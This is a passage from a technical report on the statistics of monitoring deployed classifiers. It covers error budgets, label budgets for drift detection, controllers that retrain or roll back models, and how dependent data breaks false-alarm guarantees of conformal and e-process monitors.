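Of the four sources, only drift grows after the measurement, so it determines how long the figure remains usable. The GUM accounts for the age of a calibration in its example of a voltmeter whose manufacturer states its accuracy for the period between one and two years after calibration. The user, 20 months after calibration, converts that specification into a standard deviation of 8.7 microvolts and combines it with 12 microvolts from scatter in the readings to get a combined standard deviation of 15 microvolts.

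The supplier can calculate its own expiry date for the figure by setting the largest combined standard deviation it will accept. If the limit is 2.0 points, the combined variance can be at most 4.00 squared points. The baseline, sampling and grader errors use 3.08 of this, leaving 0.92 for drift. The standard deviation from drift is 0.4 × √n points after n weeks, so its square reaches 0.92 in a little under six weeks. If grader and drift errors correlate at 0.5, the figure expires after about two and a half weeks. With a limit of 1.7 points, it would already have expired on the day of the measurement.

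Some events should invalidate the error budget immediately, even before its calculated expiry date. If the provider updates the grader, the regulator changes a rule or an engineer redefines a feature, the old estimates may no longer describe the current errors.

### Checking the budget against an audit

At the end of the 25 weeks, the supplier can have experts label 500 fresh messages and compare the error rate on those messages with the one it has been reporting. JCGM recommends comparing observed variation with the variation a budget predicts, including only the sources that can contribute to the observed variation. This comparison leaves out the baseline, because an error in it would affect both figures equally. The audit adds its own sampling error of 1.2 points. With the correlation of 0.5, the predicted standard deviation of the gap is 3.0 points, so a gap of more than 6 points would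 suggest that something is missing from the budget.

A smaller gap is only weak evidence that the budget is complete. If the supplier had overlooked a source of error with a standard deviation of 3 points, larger than any on its list, a single audit would show a gap of more than 6 points only about 16% of the time. Ten audits would measure the actual spread to within about 24%, but at one every 25 weeks they would take almost five years. Repeating the exercise on old labeled messages is quicker, but it only tests the budget against past conditions. Several gaps in a row in the same direction also suggest an uncorrected bias.

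The experts must work independently of the language model. If they saw its verdicts first, they might repeat its mistakes, and the audit would then confirm a wrong figure.

### What published monitors cover

Published monitors usually deal with some of these errors and assume the others away.

| Monitor | Baseline | Sampling | Grader | Drift after the last labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Upper confidence bound | Confidence sequence | Assumes correct labels | Not covered |
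| Zhang and colleagues | Margin from Hoeffding's inequality | Confidence sequence | Corrects automatic labels, assumes correct human ones | Not covered |
| Koebler and colleagues | Not in the limit | Not in the limit | Assumes correct labels | Sum of weekly limits |
| Li | Fixed allowance of 0.05 | E-process | Detects changes with anchors | Not covered |

Li comes closest to covering all the sources of error. The main monitor compares current scores with the strong grader's average score on items from a normal period, minus 0.05 to allow for error in that average. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the allowance is 5 percentage points, five times the supplier's baseline error. It is fixed and doesn't shrink when the operator collects more baseline data. The anchors show whether the grader has changed, but Li doesn't combine the grader's remaining error with the other errors in one figure.

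Two newer methods are designed to work with few labels. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) chooses which cases to label so that the estimated error rate has the smallest mean squared error for a fixed number of labels, which reduces the sampling error in the budget. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the current risk from a few delayed labels in a recent window, and use it to decide whether to intervene. They report almost no safety violations on tissue slides, images in different styles and simulated data. Using recent labels keeps the error from drift small, but the limit is reliable only if the labels are accurate.

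The most detailed list of grader errors comes from research on evaluating language models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the choice of prompt, model, temperature setting and grader as sources of error, along with their interactions, such as a grader that is unusually harsh on certain items. It separates noise that shrinks with averaging from the effect of design choices, which does not shrink. The supplier's sampling error is of the first kind, and its grader bias is of the second. The paper also quotes Dobriban, who wrote in 2025 that a comprehensive and unified statistical method for such evaluations "remains to be developed".

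None of these works combines baseline, sampling, grader and drift errors while accounting for their correlations. Other researchers or companies may have done so, but an operator who wants a complete budget will probably have to assemble it from separate parts. Naveed and colleagues describe teams that record what they monitor, and against which baseline, in a machine-readable, version-controlled specification. This is a practical place to keep the error budget, because a new grader or baseline can then automatically trigger a recalculation.

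## Spending a limited supply of labels

The number of labels an alarm requires depends mainly on how far the error rate has risen above the limit and how rare false alarms have to be. Suppose the limit, τ, is 5% and a model's true error rate, r, has risen to 8%. The average evidence in one label is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates, which is also the average growth in the logarithm of a gambler's wealth under the best possible bet:

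kl(r, τ) = r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ))

Here kl(r, τ) is 0.0081. With a threshold A of 1,000,000, an e-detector's wealth takes about ln A / kl(r, τ) = 13.8/0.0081, or 1,710 labels, to grow from 1 to A. The real number is somewhat higher because the operator doesn't know r in advance and so can't place the best bet.

| True error rate, with a 5% limit | Evidence per label | Labels needed | Cases needed if 1% get labels |
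|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 0.0022 | 6,360 | 636,000 |
| 8% | 0.0081 | 1,710 | 171,000 |
| 11% | 0.0287 | 480 | 48,000 |

Halving the gap between the error rate and the limit nearly quadruples the number of labels needed, whereas raising the threshold tenfold adds only 285 labels at an error rate of 8%. For the electricity supplier, whose error rate jumped to 14%, the formula gives about 1,155 labels with a threshold of 10,400, which matches the earlier delay of about six weeks.

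The table's figure of 171,000 cases applies when the operator keeps labeling 1% of cases even after the first labels look bad. A monitor that labels more cases when it finds mistakes can be much faster.

### The cost of waiting for the next label

Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, studies a budget that limits labeling only while the model works normally. Once the monitor suspects a change, it may request every label. Write b for the share of cases labeled in normal operation. If a rule decides when to request labels from past labels alone, its worst-case detection delay, in cases, is at least about

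ln A / kl(r, τ) + 1/b

The first term is the number of cases needed to collect the evidence, and the second is the wait for the next label. Cao's proof leaves out smaller terms and applies when b is small and A is large. In the example with a 5% limit and b = 1%, the bound is 1,710 + 100 = 1,810 cases. The two terms would be equal at a label rate of about 0.06%.

The argument has three steps:

1. Between requests, the rule gets no new information, so it can't react to a change. A rule that requests bK labels in K normal cases leaves gaps that average about 1/b. The worst-case criterion, which Lorden introduced, allows the change to come just after a request, so the rule has to wait out the whole gap.
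2. After the first label, the monitor still has to distinguish the changed process from a safe one with the same inputs and an error rate of exactly τ. Even if it labels every case, it gains at most kl(r, τ) of evidence per case on average.
3. Cao compares the changed process with a single safe process that covers both the wait and the collection of evidence. This shows that the two costs add up.

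The proof needs a limit on early false alarms, because a long average time to a false alarm is not enough. Suppose a monitor chooses at random, before it starts, between two plans. With probability b, it labels every case and uses the threshold A/b. Otherwise, it labels nothing and raises an alarm on the first case. Its average label rate is b, and its average time to a false alarm is at least A. But if it is still running after the first case, it labels every case and never has to wait for a label.

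Inputs can shorten the wait if the harmful change alters them. Cao calls them "free covariates" in the title because observing them uses no labels. Cao's trigger averages the inputs in each block of cases and requests every label in the next block if the average is unusually far from its old value. The alarm depends only on labels, so a harmless shift in the inputs never counts as evidence of harm. For normally distributed inputs whose mean shifts by a fixed amount, the delay falls by at least about 1/b cases, to about ln A / kl(r, τ). If the harmful change leaves the inputs the same, no rule can avoid the wait.

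### Delays on census data

Cao tested the trigger on US census records from 2018. Two models trained on Californian records predicted people's income and travel time. The data then switched to states where the models made more mistakes. With a 1% label budget, the best label-only rule took 3.4 to 3.6 times as long as the trigger on income and 4.4 to 4.6 times as long on travel time. With a 0.2% budget, the ratios rose to 12.2 to 12.9 on income and 18.4 to 19.5 on travel time. The setup favours the label-only rules, because Cao calibrated all three label-only designs with the exact Californian error rate and picked the best one after seeing the results.

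The table shows average delays for the travel-time model, whose error limit was 34.4%. In the Nebraska test, its error rate was 43.7%. In the other test, Cao kept the Californian inputs and randomly switched correct and incorrect outcomes until the error rate was 39.4%. Each setting had 500 runs, which ended 200,000 cases after the change. The numbers in brackets are runs without an alarm, which count as delays of 200,000 cases.

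| Labeling rule | Nebraska, 1% budget | Nebraska, 0.2% | Same inputs, 1% | Same inputs, 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case, no budget | 803 | 803 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Random cases | 77,356 (1) | 193,592 (446) | 185,319 (364) | 200,000 (500) |
| Best label-only rule | 3,715 | 16,682 | 9,120 | 38,346 |
| Input trigger | 838 | 858 | 191,466 (411) | 200,000 (500) |
| Input trigger and label-only rule, half the budget each | 841 | 859 | 18,634 | 70,236 (49) |

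The result for random sampling agrees with the simple calculation, which gives about 760 labels for Nebraska, or 76,000 cases if 1% are labeled. The label-only rules did much better than random sampling because they keep labeling after a mistake and pause after a run of correct decisions. Their delays were still far above Cao's lower bound. In simulations with artificial data, their extra delay was 33 to 39 times 1/b, because they usually have to restart many times before they find enough mistakes in a row to keep going. Nobody has shown whether a better label-only rule could reach the bound.

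The combined rule is safer because the trigger nearly always fails when the inputs stay the same. In Nebraska, the combined rule was almost as fast as the trigger alone. When the inputs stayed the same, it took about twice as long as the best label-only rule because it had only half the budget for label-driven requests.

A harmless shift can exhaust the budget. The income model's inputs shifted about as far in Washington, DC, as in South Dakota. Its error rate was 17.1% in California and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota, but it was only 14.9% in DC. The trigger still requested labels for about 99.8% of cases in DC. On travel time in Alaska, another harmless shift, it requested 99.98%. Cao sets the trigger's budget on Californian data, and nothing limits its requests after a shift. A supplier with 3,000 messages a week and a 1% budget would expect to label 30 a week, but the launch of a phone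 app could raise that to nearly 3,000.

One variant of the trigger treats the new inputs as normal once enough labels show that the risk is below the limit. In DC, this cut labeling to about 2% of cases over the whole period after the shift, still nearly nine times a 0.2% budget. Cao tested the variant only on income. An operator therefore also needs a hard cap on labels.

Sparse labels also affect the choice of e-detector, because the Shiryaev–Roberts total grows by 1 with every unlabeled case and the CUSUM doesn't. With a threshold of 10,000 and no change over 205,000 cases, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised a false alarm in all 500 of Cao's runs, while the CUSUM version did so in at most three.

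### MLDemon and the value of a fixed schedule

MLDemon, an earlier policy, combines regular labels with extra ones when the inputs look unusual. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDEMON*, describe the method, which they first released in 2021. For each new case, it works as follows:

1. Calculate how unusual the recent inputs are, for example by comparing the model's latest confidence scores with slightly older ones.
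2. Rank this result among all earlier ones.
3. Shorten the interval between labels if the rank is high and lengthen it if the rank is low. The budget sets the shortest interval, and the required precision sets the longest.
4. Estimate the model's accuracy from the n most recent labels.

If the operator only wants to know whether accuracy is above a threshold, MLDemon also labels less often when its estimate is far from the threshold.

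The theory assumes gradual drift. From one case to the next, the total variation distance between the data distributions is at most Δ, so the error rate also changes by at most Δ. If MLDemon labels one case in every k and aims for an error of at most ε, the longest interval k satisfies

ε = √(ln(2/ε)/(2n)) + nkΔ/2

The first term is sampling error. The second is the error from drift, because the n labels are on average about nk/2 cases old.

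Suppose the supplier's error rate can move by at most 0.4 points a week, spread over 3,000 messages. With the best choice of n, an estimate within 5 points requires one label for every 15 messages, or about 200 a week. An estimate within 2.5 points requires about 1,900 a week. An estimate within 2 points, the supplier's tolerance, would require more labels than there are messages. Apart from logarithmic factors, the label rate grows in proportion to Δ/ε³. Halving ε requires about four times as many labels, and the supplier has to collect them in half the time, before drift makes them outdated.

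Ginart and colleagues define a policy's total loss as the price of a label times the share of cases labeled, plus the average error of the accuracy estimate. The labeling term scales as Δ/ε³ and the error term as ε, so balancing them gives a loss proportional to Δ^(1/4). They prove that MLDemon and a fixed schedule both achieve this rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no policy can do better, so adaptive sampling doesn't improve the worst-case rate. If a policy requests labels only after unusual inputs, its worst-case loss doesn't shrink as drift slows, because accuracy can fall while the inputs look normal.

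Adaptive sampling can help in less adverse conditions. If accuracy moves up and down at random, MLDemon improves on a fixed schedule by a constant factor when it estimates accuracy. When it only has to decide whether accuracy is above or below a threshold, the label rate it needs falls from order Δ/ε³ to order Δ/ε².

In tests on eight data streams with a label price of 1, the average loss was 0.101 for MLDemon, 0.127 for labeling only after unusual inputs, and 0.171 for a fixed schedule. The fixed schedule did worst on average despite its better guarantee. All these results assume that experts answer immediately and are never wrong.

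Cao's finding that adaptive labeling saves time is consistent with this theory because the two address different settings. Ginart and colleagues count every label used throughout the model's life and assume that accuracy changes slowly. Cao studies sudden changes and sets no limit on labeling after a change occurs. Adaptive labeling is therefore most valuable when the operator can obtain many labels soon after a sudden change.

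### Choosing which cases to label

Labeling on a fixed schedule, such as every 100th case, guarantees that at most 99 unlabeled cases pass between a change and the next label. But the schedule can coincide with a pattern in the data. If meters send automatic reports in a regular cycle, every 100th message might come from the same kind of meter. Random sampling at 1% avoids this, but the wait for the next label is then 99 cases on average and sometimes much longer.

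Uncertainty-driven sampling labels more of the cases that the model probably gets wrong. This tends to find more mistakes, but the monitor has to correct for the uneven selection, and the correction can make the evidence too noisy to use. Cao tried such a rule on the income data with a 0.5% budget. It detected none of the harmful shifts in 1,500 runs, while random sampling with the same type of correction detected 854. The rule labeled some cases with a probability of only 0.05%, so one such label could have a weight of 2,000. To remain valid, the monitor had to place very small bets, which explain the failure more than the choice of cases does. IUPM's labeling step also picks the most uncertain cases, but it avoids this problem only because it doesn't try to limit false alarms.

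*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* shows that, without a correction, more labels can make an operator more likely to choose the worse of two models. Suppose a new model is 2 points more accurate than the old one, but the selection of cases shifts the comparison 3 points in the old model's favour, so the new model appears 1 point worse. If exactly one of the models is right on about 9% of cases, the operator would choose the worse model about 63% of the time with 100 labels and almost always with 10,000.

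Evidence-driven sampling, as in Cao's label-only rules and input trigger, changes only how many cases are labeled. While it is active, every case gets a label, so no correction for uneven selection is needed. It is the best choice for detecting sudden harm if the operator also keeps a small random sample and caps the number of labels.

### Controllers that act on the evidence

A drift-response controller uses labels to decide what to do about a change as well as to detect it. The one by Lamaakal and colleagues first tracks changes in the inputs, the model's confidence and its calibration. From these it estimates the probabilities of no drift, covariate shift, concept shift and drift in a subgroup, which help it decide how many labels to request. It then draws cases at random from a recent window and calculates an upper limit on the risk:

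upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(π²n²/(6δₜ)) / (2n)), with δₜ = 6δ/(π²t²)

Here n is the number of labels, t is the number of the check, and δ is the chance that any of the limits is ever too low. If the upper limit is within the accepted risk, the controller takes at most a low-effort action, such as recalibrating the model. Otherwise it hands cases to people and schedules retraining or a rollback to an older version.

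The controller needs labels to confirm that the risk is low, even when the model is performing well. With an accepted risk of 20%, an observed error rate of 8% and δ = 5%, the first check needs about 580 labels and the thousandth about 1,100. To show that an 8% error rate is below 10%, the supplier would need about 31,000 labels, which is three years' supply. A limit that adapts to the variance would need fewer.

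On tissue slides, the controller never exceeded the accepted risk, while a version without the upper limit exceeded it seven times and a monitor that only raised alarms exceeded it 46 times. However, the count covers only the cases the model still decides, so handing difficult cases to people improves the result without improving the model. The reported costs are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At the stated 0.05 units per label, 580 labels would cost 29 units, but the controller's total cost was 24.6. The total may leave out labels used for the checks.

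Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, present a controller that retrains only if three conditions hold: a detector has signalled drift, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If a detector signals drift but another condition fails, the controller alerts a person. A retrained model first handles 20% of cases, then all of them, while the old version stays available. The time from the change to full deployment is about

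max(D, d + θW) + (d + W₁/p) + (d + W₂)

D is the detection delay, d is the label delay, W is the length of the training window, and θ is the share of that window that needs labels. W₁ and W₂ are the numbers of labeled cases in the first and second trials, and p is the share of cases the new model handles in the first trial. With the default settings, this comes to 6,390 cases, of which the trials take 3,700. If another change arrives sooner, the controller can't finish adapting before it.

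Sadeghian and colleagues' controller did not always match or beat simpler policies, although they had expected it to. When the cost of retraining was low, frequent retraining did best across the 13 data streams, and removing the trials improved results on 11 of them. When retraining cost more, the controller beat three simpler policies at once on four streams, each within a limited range of costs. Caution is therefore worthwhile mainly when the cost of retraining is high.

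### Dividing the budget

An operator has to divide labels among fresh cases, checks on the grader and a reserve for use after an alarm. Published work gives little guidance on how to divide them, but the earlier formulas are enough for a rough plan.

The same labels can cover fresh cases and check the grader if experts and the grader judge the same cases, as in the monitor of Zhang and colleagues. The grader's verdicts can also show where expert labels are most useful. The grader that flags 474 of 10,000 decisions catches 180 real mistakes and misses another 20. With 1,000 labels, the supplier gets the most precise estimate of the error rate by checking about 345 flagged decisions and 655 unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group, and weighting each group's error rate by the group's size. This estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for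 1,000 labels spread at random over all decisions. It stays unbiased even if the grader has changed, and the same labels show how often the grader's flags are wrong. Anchors and new kinds of message still need some labels of their own.

The size of the reserve depends on what the supplier plans to do after an alarm. Suppose it would retrain the classifier on 1,890 labels from after the change, the default minimum for Sadeghian and colleagues' controller. It would then compare the two versions on fresh messages. Their test counts only the messages that exactly one version gets right and calculates

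z = (new version right − old version right) / √(new version right + old version right)

The new version passes if z is at least 1. Suppose it reduces the error rate from 14% to 8%, with only the old version wrong on 8% of messages and only the new version wrong on 2%. With about 240 labels, it then has a 97% chance of passing. A new version with the same error rate as the old one would pass about 16% of the time. The whole response therefore takes about 2,130 labels.

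At 200 labels a week, the supplier would have the roughly 2,130 labels it needs about 11 weeks after the change. If it instead reserves 1,000 of its 10,400 yearly labels, it has about 181 a week for monitoring, and the alarm comes after a little over six weeks instead of a little under six. By then the supplier has about 1,155 labels from after the change, and the reserve covers the other 975. It can finish about four weeks sooner, minus the time the experts need to label the extra messages.

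A false alarm could waste the reserve, so the supplier should release the labels in stages. To check the alarm, it can run the earlier £20 betting test on fresh labels, which typically takes about 380 labels at a 14% error rate. If the test confirms the alarm, the supplier can use the same labels for retraining.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) shows how quickly a poorly chosen trigger can use up a limited budget. The study limited the number of retrainings, not the number of labels, and assumed that every label arrived immediately. With models that stayed fixed between retrainings, a trigger based on a simple error threshold used 66% to 77% of its budget before the drift began. ADWIN used only about 30% of its budget under gradual drift. On simulated data, retraining on a fixed schedule gave accuracy 9 to 16 points higher than either trigger after abrupt or gradual drift. The triggers did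 slightly better only when the data kept switching between two patterns, and that difference could be due to chance.

Slower retraining even raised the error-threshold trigger's accuracy after abrupt drift from 49% to 72%, because the trigger could not start another retraining while one was in progress and so had some budget left when the drift came. A minimum interval between withdrawals from a label reserve would protect the reserve in the same way.

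The supplier can also stop labeling once the remaining labels can't change its decision. If the new version leads the old one by 12 correct answers and only 10 labels remain, the old one can't catch up. The controller in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* uses a version of this rule, and also stops when the possible gain in accuracy is worth less than another label. On two sets of distorted images, it reached similar accuracy with over 90% fewer labels than a method that always used its full allowance.

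## When observations are not independent

The label-budget calculations counted every label as separate evidence. But successive cases often resemble one another, and a monitor that ignores this understates the uncertainty in its estimates. Keeping real records in their original order was enough to give Prati and de Faria's detector false-alarm rates of 68% to 99%.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the dependent ones collected. For data in time order, it depends on the autocorrelations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, where ρₖ is the correlation between observations k steps apart. If each observation has variance σ², the average of n observations has a variance of approximately

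(σ²/n) × (1 + 2 Σ ρₖ)

The sum appears because the variance of a total includes a covariance for every pair of observations. Independent observations would give σ²/n, so

effective sample size = n / (1 + 2 Σ ρₖ)

Suppose a classifier makes its mistakes in streaks, so that the correlation between one result and the next is 0.9 and shrinks by a tenth with each further step. These correlations add up to 0.9/0.1 = 9. Dividing 10,000 observations by 1 + 2 × 9 = 19 shows that they carry about as much information as 526 independent ones. At an error rate of 8%, the measured rate then has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.27. A single test for a rise that assumes independence and is designed for a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of about 35%.

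Cases can also be related because they come from the same person or event. If each user contributes m cases and any two cases from one user have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 cases per user and a correlation of 0.1 between cases from the same user, the variance of the average is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times what it would be if the cases were independent. This weak correlation has a large effect because each case is correlated with 49 others. If 200 users supply 10,000 cases, the effective sample size is about 1,700, and a one-sided 5% test that assumes independence raises a false alarm about 25% of the time.

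More cases from the same users would hardly help. With 500 cases each, the 200 users would supply 100,000 cases, equivalent to about 1,965 independent ones. The equivalent number could not exceed 200/0.1 = 2,000, however many cases each user supplied. An operator who pays for labels should therefore spread them over as many users as possible.

### What each guarantee requires

| Requirement | Dependence it allows | Methods that rely on it |
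|---|---|---|
| Independence | None | Ordinary confidence intervals, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, the limit on the running risk |
| Exchangeability | The same dependence between all pairs of observations | PITMonitor and other conformal test martingales |
| A limit on the mean given the past | Any dependence that keeps the next observation's expected value within the limit | E-processes and e-detectors that bet on each new loss |

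Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent. An ace on the first card lowers the chance of an ace on the second and on the tenth by the same amount. Most data in time order are not exchangeable, because today's messages resemble yesterday's more than last month's.

The earlier betting argument needs only the third requirement, that the next message have at most a 10% chance of being a mistake given everything the gambler has seen. Past results may influence which messages arrive and how varied they are, as long as that chance stays at or below 10%.

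This tolerance for dependence means that the monitor tracks the risk given the past rather than the long-run risk. Suppose the electricity supplier's classifier gets 4% of messages wrong in calm weather and 24% in stormy periods, which last for weeks and cover a fifth of the year. Its long-run error rate is 8%, within the 10% limit. But once a storm has begun, the next message has a 24% chance of being misclassified, so the gambler makes money and the monitor can raise an alarm. The alarm is correct about the risk given the past, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the long-run risk exceeds the limit.

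A confidence sequence built on the same argument covers the average of the conditional means:

(E[Z₁ | past] + E[Z₂ | past] + … + E[Zₜ | past]) / t

where Zᵢ is the loss on case i and "past" means everything before that case. The gap between the observed error rate and the long-run one therefore has two parts. One is the gap between the observed rate and this average, which the sequence limits. The other is the gap between this average and the long-run rate, which it doesn't limit. In the example with 10,000 observations, if each result depends only on the one before, the observed rate differs from the average of conditional means by a standard deviation of 0.12 points, but from the long-run rate by 1.2 points. The sequence would be very precise about a quantity that the operator may not want.

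Even when messages are not independent, a random sample can be used to estimate the error rate in the fixed set it was drawn from. If the supplier draws 200 messages at random from a week's 3,000, the sample gives a valid estimate of the share of mistakes among those 3,000, even if a power cut produced 60 near-copies. The estimate is less reliable for the following week, when a different power cut may produce different copies.

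In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) uses an e-process to monitor a simulated robot that estimates its position from noisy distance measurements. At each of 500 steps, the monitor projects the estimate onto a random direction and checks whether the true position falls inside the robot's 90% range. The robot drifted in a way that its software did not account for. The monitor raised no alarms in 20 runs at half the standard amount of drift, three alarms at the standard amount, and nine at double the standard amount.

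Valentin argues that these results need no correction for dependence, because an e-process requires only that the range has a 90% chance of containing the true position given the past. This condition is stronger than containing the true position 90% of the time overall. Successive estimates share most of their information, so a robot that was badly wrong at one step will probably be wrong at the next. Its ranges could contain the true position 90% of the time overall and still have less than a 90% chance of containing it after every miss.

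### A forecaster monitored by its own errors

*The Premise Is the Problem*, a study from October 2026, measured how far a false-alarm guarantee can fail when the data are not exchangeable. At every time step, a fixed forecasting model predicts the next 96 values of a series, and an adapter learns from the model's errors and corrects its forecasts. A conformal test martingale monitors the same errors by betting on the ranks of new scores, as PITMonitor does, and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. The alarm changes how the adapter learns.

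Successive forecasts overlap. One covers steps 1 to 96 and the next covers steps 2 to 97, so they share 95 of their 96 true values. A single unusual value enters 96 successive scores, and the monitor counts each score as new evidence.

To isolate the effect of the overlap, the researchers simulated series in which nothing changed. The score was the sum of the 96 squared errors, divided by the noise variance. In one version, each forecast had independent noise. In the other, all forecasts took their noise from one series, so overlapping forecasts shared some of it. A fixed scorer used the true values and noise level, while a learning adapter estimated them. Each version had 60 runs of 20,000 steps. The monitor's false-alarm limit was 5%, so on average at most three of the 60 runs should raise a false alarm.

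| Scorer | Noise | Runs with a false alarm, of 60 | False alarms using every 96th score | Using equally many consecutive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fresh | 2–3 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fixed | Overlapping | 58–59 | 0.9% | 73.5% |
| Learning | Fresh | 1–2 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Learning | Overlapping | 54–55 | 0.3% | 71.9% |

The ranges come from three sets of random numbers for breaking ties. The last two columns give the share of 5,760 shorter sequences, each with 208 or 209 scores, that raised an alarm.

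### What the study proves

For the fixed scorer, the researchers prove that overlapping scores are not exchangeable. The first and second scores are dependent because they share 95 noise terms, while the first and 97th share none and are independent. Exchangeability would require both pairs to have the same joint distribution.

The correlation between scores k steps apart is (96 − k)/96, for k up to 96. Putting these values into the formula for effective sample size gives a denominator of 96, so 20,000 overlapping scores carry about as much information about the average score as 208 independent ones.

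They also prove that keeping only every 96th score restores the 5% limit for the fixed scorer. Scores that far apart use separate noise values, which makes them independent. The proof doesn't extend to the learning adapter, because each of its scores depends on all the earlier labels through what the adapter has learned. The 0.3% rate is therefore an experimental result without a guarantee.

The difference between fresh and overlapping noise was similar when forecasts covered 24 or 192 steps and when the noise was itself correlated. When the noise had frequent extreme values, the learning adapter also had false alarms in 11 of 60 runs with fresh noise.

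In another simulation, false alarms had a different cause. The adapter began with a poor estimate of the noise level and corrected it during monitoring. As the estimate improved, the adapter's average score rose from 90 to 96, so new scores tended to exceed old ones. The monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs, although the process producing the data did not drift. When the noise estimate was kept fixed, the monitor raised an alarm in only one to three runs. There were no alarms when the adapter learned for 2,000 steps before monitoring began, instead of 500.

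### What happened on real data

The study then used five public series: two of transformer temperatures and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. Combining these with three forecasting models, two versions of the adapter, two schedules for receiving labels and three random seeds gave 180 runs. All 180 raised an alarm, whereas at most nine would be expected to if the scores had been exchangeable.

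These alarms are harder to interpret than those in the simulations because conditions in real series do change. They show that the scores were not exchangeable, so the guarantee never applied, but they don't show what share of the alarms was false.

Overlap explains part of the result. With the true values available immediately, keeping only every 96th score reduced the share of sequences with an alarm to 3.2%, compared with 63% for the same number of consecutive scores. When the researchers took the same number of scores in groups of neighbours, the share was 16% for groups of two, 37% for groups of four and 70% for groups of 16. On the weather series, keeping every 96th score still left alarms in 13% of sequences.

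Removing the overlap did not remove all the dependence. When the researchers scored each forecasting distance separately, so that successive scores shared no true values, 73% of 8,640 score series still set off the monitor. The original models' errors, without an adapter, set it off in all 45 runs, or in 39 when the researchers divided the errors by their recent level. An adapter can also improve forecasts without protecting its monitor from dependence. ORCA improved the forecasts on every series except weather, but its errors set off the monitor in all 45 runs.

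Some responses to the alarms did more damage than the original disturbance. Each alarm triggered a reset that increased the adapter's uncertainty about what it had learned, so new errors had a larger effect on it. After a brief disturbance in the weather data, the reset made the corrected forecasts diverge in every run with two of the three models. Across all the tests with immediate labels, including those with corrupted data, 60 of 450 runs diverged. Removing only the reset reduced that number to one. When labels arrived 96 steps later, which is more realistic, only two runs diverged even with the reset.

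### Thinning, blocks and long-run variance

Thinning means keeping only every k-th observation. With overlapping forecasts and a fixed scorer, it loses almost no information about the average score, because the 208 remaining scores contain nearly every noise value once. It loses more information when correlation fades gradually. In the example with streaks of mistakes, the operator would have to keep only every 44th observation to bring the correlation below 0.01. That leaves 227 of the 10,000 observations, less than half the effective sample size of the full set.

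Thinning can also hide a change from a monitor that watches an adapter. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, the true values shifted permanently by one unit of their normal spread. The adapter absorbed the shift within about 96 steps, so at most one thinned score was high. None of three betting methods that used thinned scores responded within 960 steps in any of 45 runs.

The original model's errors remained 14 to 17 times their usual level after the shift. An e-detector that used every 96th of these errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without a shift. It averaged 0.76 false alarms over each complete unshifted series. Still, an operator who adapts a model has good reason to keep the original running and monitor its errors.

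The operator can keep more of the data by averaging related cases in blocks and treating each average as one observation. This works well for clusters. For example, 200 users give 200 independent averages, and nothing is lost if every user has the same number of cases. In a time series, blocks have to be much longer than the correlation lasts, so there may be only a few of them.

The block bootstrap sets an alarm threshold by drawing whole blocks of consecutive observations at random from a normal period, joining them into many artificial series, and measuring how far a monitor's statistic strays by chance. The study set the threshold of a CUSUM detector this way, using 6,000 reference scores. On independent data, the detector raised a false alarm in 34% of runs with blocks of 96 scores and in 62% with blocks of 500. The reference period held only 12 separate blocks of 500, too few to estimate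 how extreme the statistic could become over a longer period.

A long-run variance estimate instead multiplies the ordinary variance by an estimate of 1 + 2 Σ ρₖ, where ρₖ is the correlation between observations k steps apart. The 1987 Newey–West method gives less weight to correlations at larger k because they are harder to estimate from the data. When the estimate included correlations up to 96 steps apart, the CUSUM detector raised false alarms in 11% of runs on independent data and in at most 1% on two kinds of correlated simulated data. Raising the limit to 250 and 500 steps increased the rate on independent data to 25% and 43%.

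On the real series, the 96-step version raised an alarm in 144 of 180 runs, including every run on four series but none on one of the transformer series. The median time to an alarm was 5,076 steps, compared with 167 for a detector that assumed independence. The long-run standard deviation was typically 6.1 times the ordinary one, so detecting a given shift takes about 37 times as many scores as it would if the scores were independent.

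### Why these methods don't repair a moving mean

Thinning, blocks and long-run variance estimates all deal with fluctuations around a fixed average. If the supplier's error rate is 6% in summer and 10% in winter, keeping only every 96th message leaves that seasonal difference in place. Longer blocks reduce the noise within each season, which makes the difference between seasons clearer. A seasonal cycle also makes distant observations look correlated, so a long-run variance estimate can treat the cycle as noise and hide a real rise in risk.

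The study tested thinning on such a case by making the noise level rise and fall by half over 5,000 steps. With the fixed scorer, every run raised an alarm, even with fresh noise. After thinning, 40% of the sequences with fresh noise and 37% of those with overlapping noise still raised one. The learning adapter reduced this to about 0.5% by modelling the changing noise level.

A different detector doesn't help if it uses the same invalid evidence. An e-detector can allow dependence, but only if each bet is fair given the past, and bets on the ranks of dependent scores are not. When the researchers fed the monitor's ranks to e-detectors, the detectors raised alarms on all 405 series, even with a threshold of 100,000. The researchers also tried WATCH, a 2025 monitor that reweights old cases to allow for covariate shift. It raised an alarm in all 180 runs, in 141 of them before the reweighting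 could begin.

### Tests conditioned on history

Another approach is to compare two responses under the same conditions, so that dependence affecting both doesn't count as evidence of a difference. *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) presents SCPT, which tests whether two responses have the same distribution given the current input and everything observed before it. The supplier could run a replacement classifier in the background on the same messages as the current one and use their outputs as the two responses.

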